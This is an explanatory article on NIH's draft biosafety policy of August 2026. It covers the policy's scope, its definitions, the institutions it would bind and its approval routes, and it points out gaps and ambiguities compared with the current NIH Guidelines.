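# The draft NIH Biosafety Policy for Research Involving Biohazards (notice NOT-OD-26-112)

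## What is the notice, and which rules would it replace?

On August 19, 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, published the Draft NIH Biosafety Policy for Research Involving Biohazards. The draft covers the safe handling of biohazards in laboratories. A biohazard here is biological material that may harm human health, such as a disease-causing virus, a toxin or certain genetically modified cells. Once final, the policy would replace the NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules (the "NIH Guidelines"), which NIH has applied to genetic engineering since 1976.

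The draft is the main part of NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), notice NOT-OD-26-112. NIH also sought comment on two draft templates, one for reporting laboratory accidents and one for the minutes of the local committees that approve experiments. NIH (2026) issued a table that compares the main current requirements with the proposed ones, but did not take comments on it. Anyone could respond through NIH's *Comment Form* (2026), by name or anonymously, until October 19, 2026.

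Respondents could raise whatever they liked, but NIH listed five topics on which it particularly wanted views:

1. The scope of the policy, including the definition of a biohazard and any gaps that NIH had left by accident.
2. The division of oversight among NIH, the institution and the individual investigator, and whether it matches the risk without needless paperwork.
3. Whether "Risk Groups", a ranking of microbes by the harm they do, still make a good starting point for judging risk, especially when scientists modify the microbe.
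4. Compliance and enforcement, including ways to encourage laboratories outside the policy to follow it voluntarily, and any biosecurity problems.
5. The guidance documents that NIH plans to issue alongside the policy.

As of early December 2026, NIH had not published a final policy or announced an extension of the comment period, so the NIH Guidelines remain in force. Under the draft, the new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text. Institutions would therefore not have to comply until about mid-2027, even if NIH finished before the end of 2026.

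### Biosafety, committees and containment

Biosafety means the practices and containment that prevent accidental exposure to harmful biological material, or its accidental release. A prick from a contaminated needle, for example, is a biosafety accident. Biosecurity means protecting the same material, and information about it, from theft, misuse and deliberate release, so a vial missing from a freezer is a biosecurity problem. The two overlap, since a locked door helps with both. The draft covers some security matters but is mainly about accidents. It sets the conditions under which laboratories may work, whereas a separate federal policy of July 2026 bans funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning certain experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous.

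People inside the university, hospital or institute that does the research make most day-to-day decisions about biosafety. The institution's Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) reviews a scientist's plan before the work begins, considering what could go wrong, whether the rooms and procedures are adequate, and whether the staff have the right training. The committee then decides whether to approve the project and sets the containment it needs. It also checks on approved work from time to time and reviews accidents. Many institutions also employ a Biological Safety Officer, who inspects laboratories, investigates incidents and advises the committee.

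The IBC is less well known than two other committees at American research institutions. Institutional Review Boards protect people who take part in studies, and Institutional Animal Care and Use Committees oversee the treatment of laboratory animals. NIH calls all three "foundational pillars" of institutional oversight, and aims in part to bring the IBC's standing closer to that of the other two.

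An IBC starts its assessment from the microbe. In the current edition of the NIH Guidelines, NIH (2024) sorts biological agents into four Risk Groups according to their effect on a healthy adult:

| Risk Group | Effect on healthy adults | Prevention or treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG1 | No association with disease | Not needed | *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain |
| RG2 | Disease that is rarely serious | Often available | Dengue viruses, West Nile virus |
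| RG3 | Serious or lethal disease | May be available | Yellow fever virus |
| RG4 | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease | Not usually available | Ebola and Marburg viruses |

The ranking is based on healthy adults, but pregnancy, a weakened immune system or some medicines can make a person much more vulnerable, as the Guidelines warn.

Biosafety Levels (BSLs) also run from 1 to 4, but they describe the laboratory and the way people work in it, whereas Risk Groups describe the microbe. At BSL-1, people work on an open bench and follow ordinary good practice. BSL-2 restricts access and adds ventilated cabinets for procedures that could throw droplets into the air. A BSL-3 laboratory draws air inward so that it does not leak into the corridor. At BSL-4, staff either wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the agent only inside sealed cabinets. The details are in *Biosafety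 in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a US government handbook.

Dengue shows why the two scales need not match. The dengue viruses belong to Risk Group 2, and under the NIH Guidelines a laboratory may grow them in culture at BSL-2. The Guidelines recommend a higher level of containment for infecting animals with dengue or studying how it spreads, because the virus has more ways to reach someone in that work. A strain that has irreversibly lost the traits that make it dangerous, on the other hand, may qualify for less containment than its parent.

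In 2024 NIH moved West Nile virus and Saint Louis encephalitis virus to Risk Group 2 to match the containment advice in the BMBL, according to the Federal Register's *Final Action Under the NIH Guidelines* (2024). Every commenter who addressed that change supported it. Such mismatches between the two scales help explain why NIH has now asked whether Risk Groups should remain the baseline or be replaced by the BMBL's Biosafety Levels.

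### From Asilomar to a condition of funding

The NIH Guidelines began as a response to a single new technique. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different sources and copy the product, called recombinant DNA, inside a living cell. Some of them worried about what they might make with it. A National Academies timeline records what followed. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues called on NIH to set up an advisory committee on the risks and proposed a conference. NIH created the committee that October. In February 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California, and discussed whether to continue a moratorium on the research. Their summary statement proposed that work go ahead with safeguards suited to the risks of each investigation. After a public meeting in February 1976, NIH issued the first Guidelines in June.

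Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, described how the guidelines worked. NIH assigned each type of recombinant DNA experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment consists of rooms, equipment and working habits. Biological containment means choosing or designing a host organism that infects few other species, or that survives poorly outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably do no harm. The national advisory committee, made up of scientists and lay members, shared responsibility for applying the rules with local committees, the forerunners of today's IBCs. Talbot also noted that the risks were still hypothetical seven years after the rules appeared. NIH had written the rules as a precaution against a poorly understood technique, with no record of accidents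 to learn from.

NIH is a research agency with no statutory power to write regulations, so it enforces the Guidelines by making compliance a term and condition of its awards. NIH requires an institution that receives any of its support for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids to apply the Guidelines to all such research that the institution conducts or sponsors. For example, if a university has one NIH grant for gene cloning, its researchers who do similar work with a private foundation's money must also follow the Guidelines. A company that takes no NIH money does not have to follow them, although it may do so voluntarily. The Guidelines also apply to work abroad that NIH funds.

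Guidelines are easier to amend than regulations, and the current edition of the NIH Guidelines lists 28 amendments to the June 1994 version. In a Federal Register notice of September 2012, NIH extended the rules to nucleic acids made entirely by synthetic means, which the original focus on joined pieces of DNA had left out. The 2024 amendment added requirements for gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. These changes kept the Guidelines up to date with new methods of genetic engineering, but whether an experiment falls under the rules still depends on the method it uses.

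### Technique as the trigger

At a covered institution, the first test of whether the NIH Guidelines apply is whether the work involves recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, regardless of how dangerous the organism is. Recombinant molecules are built by joining nucleic acids and can replicate in a living cell. Synthetic molecules are made or amplified by chemical or other means. Copies of either kind also count, as do the cells, organisms and viruses that contain them.

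The Guidelines can exclude dangerous work while covering safer work. Growing yellow fever virus, a Risk Group 3 agent that can kill, falls outside them if nobody has altered the virus. But they apply when a student puts a gene for a fluorescent protein into *E. coli* K-12, a strain that does not make healthy people ill.

Many common experiments with harmless engineered microbes, including *E. coli* K-12, baker's yeast and *Bacillus subtilis*, are exempt from IBC review, subject to listed exceptions. But some low-risk work is not exempt. Scientists who create new lines of genetically modified mice generally have to notify the IBC when they begin, and some experiments with genetically modified plants need the IBC's approval in advance.

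Unmodified pathogens are still subject to some controls. Federal law regulates the possession, use and transfer of "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, whether or not anyone has modified them. The BMBL also gives advice on natural microbes. Some institutions have added their own review requirements. The University of Maine's *Biosafety Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describe a local policy that requires the university's IBC to review work with infectious agents of Risk Group 2 and above, and with human and animal blood and tissue. Another university could leave the same work to its laboratories. The amount of review for an unmodified pathogen that is not a select agent therefore depends a good deal on where the scientist works.

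An experiment's technique determines whether the Guidelines apply, and its risk largely determines how strict they are. The Guidelines sort experiments into six categories, from those that need the NIH director's approval to those that are exempt, based on factors such as the agent's Risk Group, the use of animals and the function of the inserted gene. Using the technique to decide whether the rules apply made sense in 1976, when the technique's risks were unknown, but it makes less sense now that students routinely insert genes into bacteria.

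### Why NIH wants new rules

NIH announced the Biosafety Modernization Initiative, its plan to change this arrangement, on September 9, 2025. In *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2025) wrote that oversight should address risks beyond recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, and that some widely used, low-risk genetic techniques may no longer need as much scrutiny as they once did. Institutions would have more work from the first change and less from the second. Bhattacharya also wanted to strengthen IBCs, which he called the front lines of biosafety oversight, and invited university leaders to consider whether they support these committees as much as the ones that review human and animal research.

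NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a set of slides for a public session on February 26, described the current rules as "technique-based" and the possible new ones as "risk-based". It argued that biosafety risks do not depend only on the technique a scientist uses. The slides also noted that the Guidelines cover some research that other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, already oversee. NIH wanted to concentrate on contained biomedical laboratory research, the part closest to its mission.

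The case for a new trigger is logically strong, because a dangerous virus is dangerous whether or not anyone has modified it. The practical effect of the change is harder to judge. Neither Bhattacharya's statement nor the August notice gives figures for accidents with unmodified pathogens or for the hours that committees spend on harmless experiments, so readers cannot tell how large either problem is, or whether the time saved on low-risk work would offset the time spent on extra reviews.

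NIH spent the following months gathering opinions. It scheduled the first listening session for September 30, 2025, jointly with four regional associations of biosafety professionals from the northeastern and mid-Atlantic states (NIH, 2025). Five more sessions followed, the last in February. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the recordings have more than 4,000 views, and NIH considered over two hundred comments from the sessions and an online suggestion form as it wrote the draft. NIH also met separately with professional societies, trade associations and individual IBCs.

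The February slides gave a four-phase timetable: consultation until the end of winter, a draft in spring or summer 2026, revision in summer and fall, and a final policy in the fall, with accompanying guidance and training. NIH released the draft on schedule, but late in the spring and summer period. With comments open until October 19, NIH had only about two months to read them, revise the text and publish the final policy before winter.

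At the February session NIH also told its audience that "this is not a re-write of the NIH Guidelines" but a new framework built on the old foundation. The draft has a new test for coverage but keeps the local committees, the four Risk Groups and the link to funding, and its definition of a gene drive repeats the 2024 wording almost exactly. NIH plans to move the list that assigns microbes to Risk Groups from an appendix to the Guidelines into the supplementary materials, along with its more detailed instructions on containment practices, training and occupational health for research with Risk Group 3 influenza viruses.

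## Which research and which institutions would be covered?

The draft policy would apply to "all biomedical research, in laboratory settings, involving biohazards", so its reach depends on how NIH defines those words. Research involves biohazards if it meets two conditions. It must carry a known or potential risk to human health, and it must involve at least one of four classes of material:

1. Wild-type bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause disease in humans. "Wild type" means naturally occurring, without deliberately introduced genetic modifications.
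2. Genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants.
3. Toxins, prions and other self-aggregating proteins. Prions are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, and they cause fatal brain diseases.
4. Cells or organisms, other than plants, that contain anything from the first three classes.

Unmodified yellow fever virus, which the NIH Guidelines do not cover, would meet both conditions, as would a mouse infected with it. In March, ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, asked NIH to include unmodified agents of Risk Group 2 and above, as well as toxins, and the draft includes both.

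### What the key terms mean

NIH defines biomedical research as research on a topic within its mission. That mission includes basic knowledge of living systems as well as medicine, so "biomedical" may exclude less research than it seems to. It could still exclude some environmental work. The slides for NIH's February session, *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026), listed microbes for cleaning up pollution under the current scope but not under the proposed one.

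The draft defines a laboratory as any space that operates at BSL-1 to BSL-4, including animal rooms, shared facilities and clinical settings. The policy covers only research, so a hospital would not need approval under it to grow bacteria from patients' samples for diagnosis, but a scientist in the same hospital would need approval to study those bacteria.

Some of the narrower definitions leave gaps. The draft defines a toxin as "a protein or peptide produced by living organisms that causes harm in humans". Saxitoxin, which causes paralytic shellfish poisoning, is a select toxin under federal law, but a literal reading of the draft would exclude it because it is a small molecule, not a protein. The coverage of human cells is also unclear. The fourth class covers cells that contain a pathogen, but nobody can be sure what is in a fresh tissue sample. NIH's list of work that needs committee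 approval includes cells taken directly from the body that "may be contaminated". NIH also lists "well-characterized cell lines" as suitable for lighter review, but doesn't state whether a cell line must be modified or infected to be covered. A laboratory with an ordinary, unmodified human cell line could reasonably conclude that the policy applies or that it doesn't.

The condition about human health is harder to apply than the list of materials because NIH gives no threshold for a "potential" risk. Its categories of review include harmless marker genes and genetically modified microbes from Risk Group 1, which suggests that NIH considers even a slight risk enough. If NIH does, the condition would exclude little research involving the listed materials, but someone would still have to decide which research, if any, it excludes. The draft makes the principal investigator, the scientist in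 charge of the project, responsible for ensuring that no research within its scope starts without approval. In practice, the investigator would often also be the first to judge whether the work is within scope.

One drawback of moving from technique to risk is that scientists may disagree about whether an experiment could harm anyone, whereas they know whether they have used recombinant DNA. In the current Guidelines, NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". An institution could reduce the problem by having its biosafety staff make the decision, but the draft does not require that.

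### A wider definition of genetic modification

The NIH Guidelines cover a change to an organism only if it involves recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. The draft's definition of genetic modification still includes putting nucleic acids into a cell, organism or virus if they can permanently alter its genome, replicate there, or lead the cell to make RNA or protein. It adds stable changes to the genome caused by passaging, reassortment, chemicals or radiation. Passaging means growing a microbe through a series of cultures or animals, so that mutations build up. Reassortment happens when related viruses, such as two strains of influenza, infect the same cell and exchange whole segments of their genomes.

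Suppose two laboratories end up with the same mutation in the same virus, one with synthetic DNA and the other by passaging. The Guidelines apply only to the laboratory that used synthetic DNA, although the two viruses are equally dangerous. The draft would treat both viruses as genetically modified.

If the virus already causes human disease, the policy would apply with or without the mutation, and the wider definition would mainly affect who reviews the work. The definition matters more for microbes that do not naturally make people ill. For example, an animal virus that adapts to human cells during passaging would count as genetically modified and would pose a potential risk to health. The Guidelines do not apply to that experiment unless it uses recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids.

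The wider definition also covers work that few people would worry about. Geneticists have used X-rays to produce mutant fruit flies since the 1920s, and under the draft those flies would be genetically modified organisms. The definition would include messenger RNA too, because cells translate it into protein. The Guidelines exempt most laboratory work with synthetic nucleic acids of this kind if they cannot replicate, are not designed to change the genome permanently and do not produce an extremely potent toxin.

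The draft has no equivalent of the Guidelines' long list of exemptions, which includes many routine experiments with *E. coli* K-12. It would require advance approval for research with genetically modified RG1 agents, though one committee member could give it. The draft would add paperwork for these experiments, despite NIH's aim of "removing red tape for low-risk research". ABSA International had recommended more exemptions for work that laboratories can do safely at BSL-1.

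NIH also needs to clarify how much passaging makes a microbe genetically modified. All microbes mutate as they grow, and laboratories routinely transfer them to fresh cultures to keep them alive. The definition of wild type refers to "deliberately introduced" modifications, but the clause on passaging does not mention intent. A strain that has picked up a stable mutation by accident could therefore be wild type under one definition and genetically modified under the other.

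### Which institutions would have to comply

NIH would enforce the policy through the terms of its funding, as it does with its current rules. Those rules cover an institution only if it receives NIH funding for genetic engineering, but the new policy would cover any institution that receives NIH funding.

At a college whose only NIH grant pays for a survey of teenagers' sleep, one biologist might use a foundation's money to insert genes into bacteria, and another might study unmodified *Salmonella* with a company's money. The Guidelines apply to neither biologist, because the college has no NIH support for genetic engineering, but the draft would apply to both. It would also apply to research already under way when the policy takes effect. CITI Program (2026), which provides training in research compliance, advises institutions to consider the draft's effect on all their research, not only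 on NIH-funded projects.

The draft is less clear about what counts as a single institution. The Guidelines define an institution as "any public or private entity", but the draft does not define the term. It therefore leaves open whether an NIH award to one campus would make the policy apply to a whole university system, or whether a grant to a subsidiary would make it apply to the whole company.

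Outside the United States, the Guidelines cover research that NIH supports, plus some human trials of materials developed with NIH money. Scientists must follow the host country's rules. If there are none, a suitable committee must approve the work and the national government must accept it in writing. The draft has no separate provisions for foreign institutions, so read literally, it would require a foreign university with one NIH award to apply American rules to all its research with biohazards, including work that its own government funds. NIH probably does not intend this, but the final text should rule it out.

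Companies and private institutes that take no NIH money would still not be covered, though they could comply voluntarily. The Guidelines have a section for volunteers, with provisions on committee approval and the protection of proprietary data. The draft replaces it with one paragraph encouraging voluntary compliance. A company worried about its trade secrets would have less reason to volunteer than it does now, particularly since the draft would also require committees to publish their minutes and accident reports.

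This is the largest gap in coverage, and NIH cannot close it through the terms of its grants. According to NIH (2026), Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of pathogen research, asked for a policy with "universal applicability" and for Congress to put it into law. ABSA International also wants a single framework for assessing biological risk, regardless of who funds the research. Not everyone outside the rules would welcome them. In *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, the Association of Public Health Laboratories noted that some public health laboratories do not fall under the Guidelines, and said it would watch whether NIH extended its oversight beyond federally funded research.

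Some other rules cover laboratories without NIH funding. The select agent regulations apply to anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research applies to institutions that receive life sciences funding from any federal agency, and these institutions are expected to monitor certain work that the government does not fund. Neither covers a private company that takes no federal money and works with an ordinary Risk Group 2 bacterium.

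### Exclusions at covered institutions

The draft would exclude several kinds of work, even at a university with NIH funding. The clearest exclusion is for genetically modified plants. The current Guidelines require IBC approval before some plant experiments and notice to the committee for others, with stricter containment for plants that are noxious weeds or can breed with them. The draft would remove all of these requirements. The exclusion applies only to the plant itself, so the policy would still cover a toxin extracted from a plant.

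The argument for dropping plants is that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) already regulates many of them. But USDA does not require a permit for every experiment. NIH (2026) recorded that members of the American Society for Microbiology disagreed about plants when they met with NIH in February. Some thought that non-biomedical plant research was outside an IBC's job, while others wanted IBCs to keep reviewing it so that research without a USDA permit would not go unchecked. USDA's rules may also change. The department asked this year whether its system for genetically engineered plants and microbes is still appropriate, according to *Comments to USDA Regarding Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the think tank ITIF's response.

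The draft also excludes the deliberate release of organisms outside containment, such as a field trial of modified mosquitoes, but the laboratory work before the trial would remain covered. It excludes unmodified RG1 microbes, so a student who grows natural baker's yeast would need no approval. It also exempts gene therapies and similar products that doctors give to a single patient outside a trial, under the Food and Drug Administration's expanded access rules.

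The exclusion for work under other agencies is the hardest to interpret. The Guidelines let an experiment go ahead without NIH's own review once another federal agency has approved it, but they keep the IBC's oversight in place. Under the draft's broader wording, research that another agency regulates "may proceed under the oversight of the other federal agency" once it has the necessary approvals. A laboratory registered to work with a select agent might conclude that it no longer needs its IBC. Other parts of the draft suggest that it still would, since they require IBC approval for select agent toxins and for all wild-type RG3 and RG4 agents. If NIH means to waive only its own review, as it does now, it should say so, because the broader reading would remove some of the most dangerous research from IBC oversight.

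### Four cases

The table applies the draft to four projects. African swine fever is a lethal disease of pigs that does not infect people.

| Project | Potential risk to human health? | Listed material? | NIH funding at the institution? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university develops drought-resistant, genetically modified maize | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| A university studies unmodified African swine fever virus | No | No | Yes | No |
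| A university studies unmodified *Salmonella* with a company's money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company with no NIH funds does the same *Salmonella* study itself | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The maize would be excluded even if it did pose a risk to health, because the list of materials leaves out modified plants. A genetically modified bacterium that attacks maize is on the list, because it is a modified organism other than a plant, so only the condition about human health excludes it. NIH states in its table of changes that plant pathogens that do not cause human disease are not covered.

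The draft focuses on risks to people. It would not cover unmodified swine fever virus, although the select agent rules control it because an escape could devastate pig farms. If scientists modified the virus, it would join the draft's list of materials, and coverage would depend on whether the change could create a risk to humans. The current Guidelines apply to the modified virus whether or not it could infect people.

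The two *Salmonella* projects carry the same risk. The policy would cover the company if it accepted a small NIH grant, since the draft applies "regardless of NIH funding level or funding mechanism". The company would also have to comply if an NIH-funded university sponsored the study, because the draft makes institutions responsible for research they sponsor as well as conduct.

### The meaning of "biological agent"

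NIH defines a biological agent as a bacterium, virus, fungus or parasite that causes human disease. The draft also refers to "RG1 biological agents", but Risk Group 1 (RG1) consists of microbes that are not associated with disease in healthy adults, so the definition, taken literally, excludes most of them.

The contradiction could affect how much review a safe experiment gets. The draft allows a single committee member to approve work with "genetically modified RG1 biological agents". If a harmless yeast is not a biological agent, that provision does not cover it, and the work could fall under the general rule that the full committee approves research with genetically modified organisms. Some yeast experiments would still qualify for lighter review under other headings, but a cautious institution might send the rest to the full committee, even though NIH clearly meant them to get lighter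 review.

Some RG1 microbes can infect people with weakened immune systems. These microbes cause human disease and so meet the definition, but a note in the draft excludes all unmodified RG1 agents. A laboratory would probably follow the note, even if one of its staff were vulnerable.

A more serious problem arises with newly discovered animal viruses. Suppose researchers find a bat virus that resembles a known human pathogen but isn't known to have made anyone ill. It poses a potential risk to human health, but the list of materials includes wild-type agents only if they "cause disease in humans", and this one may not. Elsewhere, the draft requires NIH's approval for research on zoonotic agents that have no established containment level, and it defines "zoonotic" to include agents that scientists reasonably suspect of passing from animals to people. NIH evidently wants the policy to cover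 the bat virus, but a laboratory could cite the phrase "cause disease in humans" to argue that the policy doesn't.

NIH could easily fix both problems by defining a biological agent as any bacterium, virus, fungus or parasite, and by changing the first class of material to agents that cause, or may cause, disease in humans.

### Gene drives and the environment

An accidental release of a gene drive organism might do lasting damage to an ecosystem without making anyone ill. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2023) told NIH that gene drives differ from other technologies because they could cause rapid, irreversible genetic change across a population. In its notice on the 2024 amendment, NIH (2024) called for considering how an unintended release could affect humans, other populations of organisms and the environment, and the draft repeats that requirement.

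A project has to meet the condition about human health before any of the draft's other requirements apply. A gene drive in malaria mosquitoes is obviously connected to health, but one in an insect that eats fruit crops may not be, and it may not be biomedical research either. A laboratory could therefore argue that the policy does not cover its work on the fruit pest. However, the draft requires at least BSL-2 for research with gene drive organisms and an expert in ecological risk to help review it. Those requirements make little sense if NIH intends to leave out organisms whose main risk is ecological.

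Plants with gene drives would lose their coverage. The current Guidelines set a minimum level of plant containment for them, but the draft excludes modified plants and makes no exception for gene drives.

It is also unclear whether the draft covers gene drives that occur naturally. Commenters on the 2024 amendment wanted NIH to specify that its definition meant engineered ones. NIH (2024) responded that the Guidelines cover only contained gene drive research that involves recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. The draft removes that limit, so the 2024 response no longer settles the question.

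NIH could fix the main inconsistency by extending the test to gene drive organisms that threaten human health or the environment. Covering environmental risks from all biohazards would bring back much of the plant and animal research that NIH has decided to leave to other agencies. One biosafety professional in ABSA International's survey suggested moving in that direction and called the existing Risk Groups "very humancentric".

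## Who would have to approve an experiment?

The draft policy would require approval for every project within its scope before work starts, through one of three routes depending on the risk. The riskiest or least understood research would need approval from both NIH and the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The full IBC would decide on most other projects, but it could leave lower-risk ones to one member or a small group of members, which NIH calls delegated review.

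| Who approves | Research |
|---|---|
| NIH and the IBC | Newly found, designed or animal-borne agents with no Risk Group or recommended containment in the BMBL; first requests to lower containment for RG3 or RG4 agents; first requests to keep gene drive organisms below BSL-2 |
| The full IBC | Unmodified RG3 and RG4 agents; genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants; select agent toxins, prions and similar proteins; cells taken directly from the body that may carry an infection; lower containment for RG2 agents, or for RG3 and RG4 agents if NIH has already allowed it; some clinical research |
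| One IBC member or a subgroup | Unmodified RG2 agents; genetically modified RG1 agents; transgenic organisms at BSL-1; plasmids and certain disabled viral vectors that carry marker genes or other low-risk genes; well-characterized cell lines; toxins that are not select agents; minor changes to approved projects |

Transgenic organisms carry genes that scientists have added. A plasmid is a small circle of DNA that can carry genes into cells, and a viral vector is a virus adapted for the same purpose.

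On every route, the investigator first assesses the risk and proposes containment. The IBC, or the member acting for it, then makes its own assessment. Members may not take part in approving a project they work on or have a financial interest in.

Approvals would last for at most three years, after which the investigator would have to resubmit the project as if it were new. During the approval period, the IBC or its delegate would have to approve any change that could affect safety. The current Guidelines call for committees to review projects periodically but set no expiry date, so the limit would create regular extra work, even for projects that have not changed.

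### Research that needs NIH's approval

NIH would set the minimum containment level for microbes that the BMBL does not cover. This applies to agents that are "emerging" (newly found in nature), "novel" (deliberately designed) or "zoonotic" (suspected of passing from animals to people). The IBC would petition NIH for a level and could not approve the work until NIH, and any other authority with jurisdiction, had agreed. The IBC could then require stricter containment than NIH had set, but not weaker.

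The definition of "novel" needs narrowing. As written, it covers any deliberately designed organism that does not exist in nature, including *E. coli* with an added fluorescence gene. NIH clearly doesn't want to review every such experiment, since it lists modified RG1 agents under delegated review.

NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), a record of its meeting with members of the American Society for Microbiology, includes a suggestion to give Biological Safety Officers more power and autonomy instead of requiring NIH's approval for certain experiments. A safety officer knows the building and the staff, and can probably answer faster. NIH promises to handle requests to lower containment "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. But the officer works for the institution that wants the research to go ahead, and the officer may never have dealt with a similar agent. The case for a federal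 decision is therefore strongest for new agents, with which local officers have the least experience.

The draft would also end two kinds of review that NIH carries out now. Under the current Guidelines, the NIH director must approve a proposal before scientists transfer drug resistance to a microbe that is not known to acquire it naturally, if the resistance could make a disease harder to control. NIH must first publish the proposal in the Federal Register for at least 15 days of comment. The draft does not list these experiments among those that need NIH's approval, but the July 2026 policy would cover some of them. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological research societies, that policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research includes making an agent resistant to useful treatments, if the work could have significant negative consequences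 for society. Resistance experiments outside that definition would generally need only local approval.

The other review concerns the cloning of genes for extremely potent toxins, such as tetanus and diphtheria toxins. The Guidelines require both NIH and the IBC to approve it. The draft puts research with toxin proteins that are not select agents under delegated review. Neither of these toxins is a select agent, so one IBC member might be able to approve work that now needs a federal decision. At the February meeting, some microbiologists told NIH that certain toxin experiments are more a matter of chemical safety than of biosafety, but that IBCs may be the right bodies to review some cloning of toxins. The draft's entry on toxins does not make this distinction, which is sensible because a bacterium that makes a toxin can multiply and a purified toxin cannot.

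### The full committee and delegated review

The full IBC would review anything within the policy's scope that the draft does not assign elsewhere. Delegated review would be new. NIH states in its table of changes that the current Guidelines do not permit it.

A member who approves a project by delegated review would have to notify the IBC at the time and report the approval in full at its next meeting, for the minutes. A member with doubts could refer the project to the full committee. Delegation would be optional, so a cautious university could keep sending every project to the full IBC, though it would then save no time.

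An IBC must include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community, and they would usually learn of a delegated approval only after the decision. That matters little for a harmless yeast but more for some of the unmodified pathogens on the delegated list. Risk Group 2 is a wide category that, in the current Guidelines, includes rabies virus, wild polioviruses and the anthrax bacterium. The anthrax bacterium is a select agent, so federal regulations would still control who may hold it, but one IBC member could approve the research. The draft requires the full committee to approve work with toxins on the select agent list, and NIH could easily extend that rule to the pathogens on the list.

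NIH also needs to explain what happens when a project fits two categories. Suppose a scientist uses a plasmid to put a fluorescence gene into *Salmonella*, an RG2 bacterium. The full IBC reviews "genetically modified cells, viruses, or organisms", but delegated review covers plasmids that carry marker genes. The draft does not limit delegated review of these plasmids to harmless hosts, so a literal reader could apply it even to a plasmid in an RG3 bacterium. Unlike the Guidelines, the draft has no rule for experiments that fall into several categories, except that the full IBC reviews whatever is "not otherwise specified in other sections". In this case, that phrase favors the lighter, delegated review.

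### Clinical research

Today, an IBC must approve trials that put recombinant genetic material into people, and most of those that use synthetic genetic material. These include trials of messenger RNA. The draft would require approval for trials of three kinds of product:

- products that can replicate, integrate into a person's genome or be shed from the body;
- products that need riskier handling, such as those that staff give as an aerosol or infuse into the bladder;
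- unmodified pathogens of RG2 or above.

A trial of an injected messenger RNA vaccine would probably no longer need IBC approval. A "challenge" trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a drug or vaccine, would need it even if the pathogen were unmodified. The Guidelines do not cover a challenge trial with a natural malaria parasite, for example.

Basing the review on what the product can do is a clear improvement, but the draft doesn't say whether clinical products outside its list need review. The list of clinical research appears in the part of the draft that sends unspecified research to the full IBC by default, so a cautious hospital might continue to submit its messenger RNA trials. NIH could prevent this by stating that clinical products outside the list need no IBC review.

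The draft would keep the current Guidelines' limited oversight of clinical trials, which follows changes NIH proposed in *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018). NIH would stop reviewing gene transfer trials itself, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already received the same protocols and safety reports. IBCs would leave matters such as consent forms to the committees that protect research participants. Under the draft, the IBC considers biosafety questions, such as how staff give the product and whether participants might shed it, and may end its oversight once the last participant has had the final dose. No trial may start until every other required body has also approved it.

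However, the draft omits the current requirement that the approval come from the IBC at the trial site. It is unclear whether a university that runs a trial at ten hospitals would need ten approvals or one. Local review has some value because the hazards depend partly on each site's pharmacy, treatment room and staff.

Doctors who treat a single patient under FDA's expanded access rules would not need an IBC's approval, even for a product that can replicate. The exception includes emergency use, but not programs that give the same product to a group of patients. The Guidelines already have this exception for gene therapies, and NIH said in 2018 that it wanted the IBC's role to match FDA's guidance on individual patients. FDA would still oversee the treatment, but nobody would have to check the local biosafety arrangements.

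### Lowering containment

A laboratory may want to work at a lower Biosafety Level than usual if it uses a weakened strain or if its experiment creates little chance of exposure. According to NIH's table, IBCs currently need the agency's approval to lower containment for any project, but the Guidelines let them lower it themselves for some cloning and influenza experiments.

The draft would let the full IBC lower containment for RG2 agents, modified or not. For RG3 and RG4 agents, NIH would decide the first request. The IBC's chair or the Biological Safety Officer would send NIH a description of the agent and the planned experiments, the IBC's risk assessment, the proposed Biosafety Levels, and the evidence that the agent is weaker or has lost a function.

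NIH would have to publish its approvals, which would give committees across the country a common reference. Once NIH had allowed certain RG3 or RG4 research at a lower level, the full IBC at any other institution could approve the same research without another NIH review.

The draft does not explain how similar the second project must be. A laboratory might cite a decision about a weakened virus in cell culture to justify infecting animals with it, although animals can bite, scratch and shed the virus. NIH could give IBCs the test that the Guidelines already contain for drug resistance experiments. Under that test, NIH may treat an experiment as equivalent to one it has approved before only if there are no substantive differences and no new information that would change the safety assessment. NIH should also publish its refusals, which the draft does not require. Otherwise, a committee might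 approve work under an old decision without knowing that NIH had since rejected a nearly identical request.

More basically, it is unclear what counts as "lower". The draft says that laboratories can often handle RG3 agents at BSL-3, but that the right level can be higher or lower. HIV is an RG3 agent, yet the current Guidelines allow laboratories to grow research quantities of it in a BSL-2 facility with extra precautions. Those laboratories would need NIH's permission to continue until it published a decision on HIV if BSL-3 is the baseline for every RG3 agent, but they may not need it if the baseline is the BMBL's advice for each agent. NIH should specify the baseline, particularly as the draft would cover unmodified HIV for the first time.

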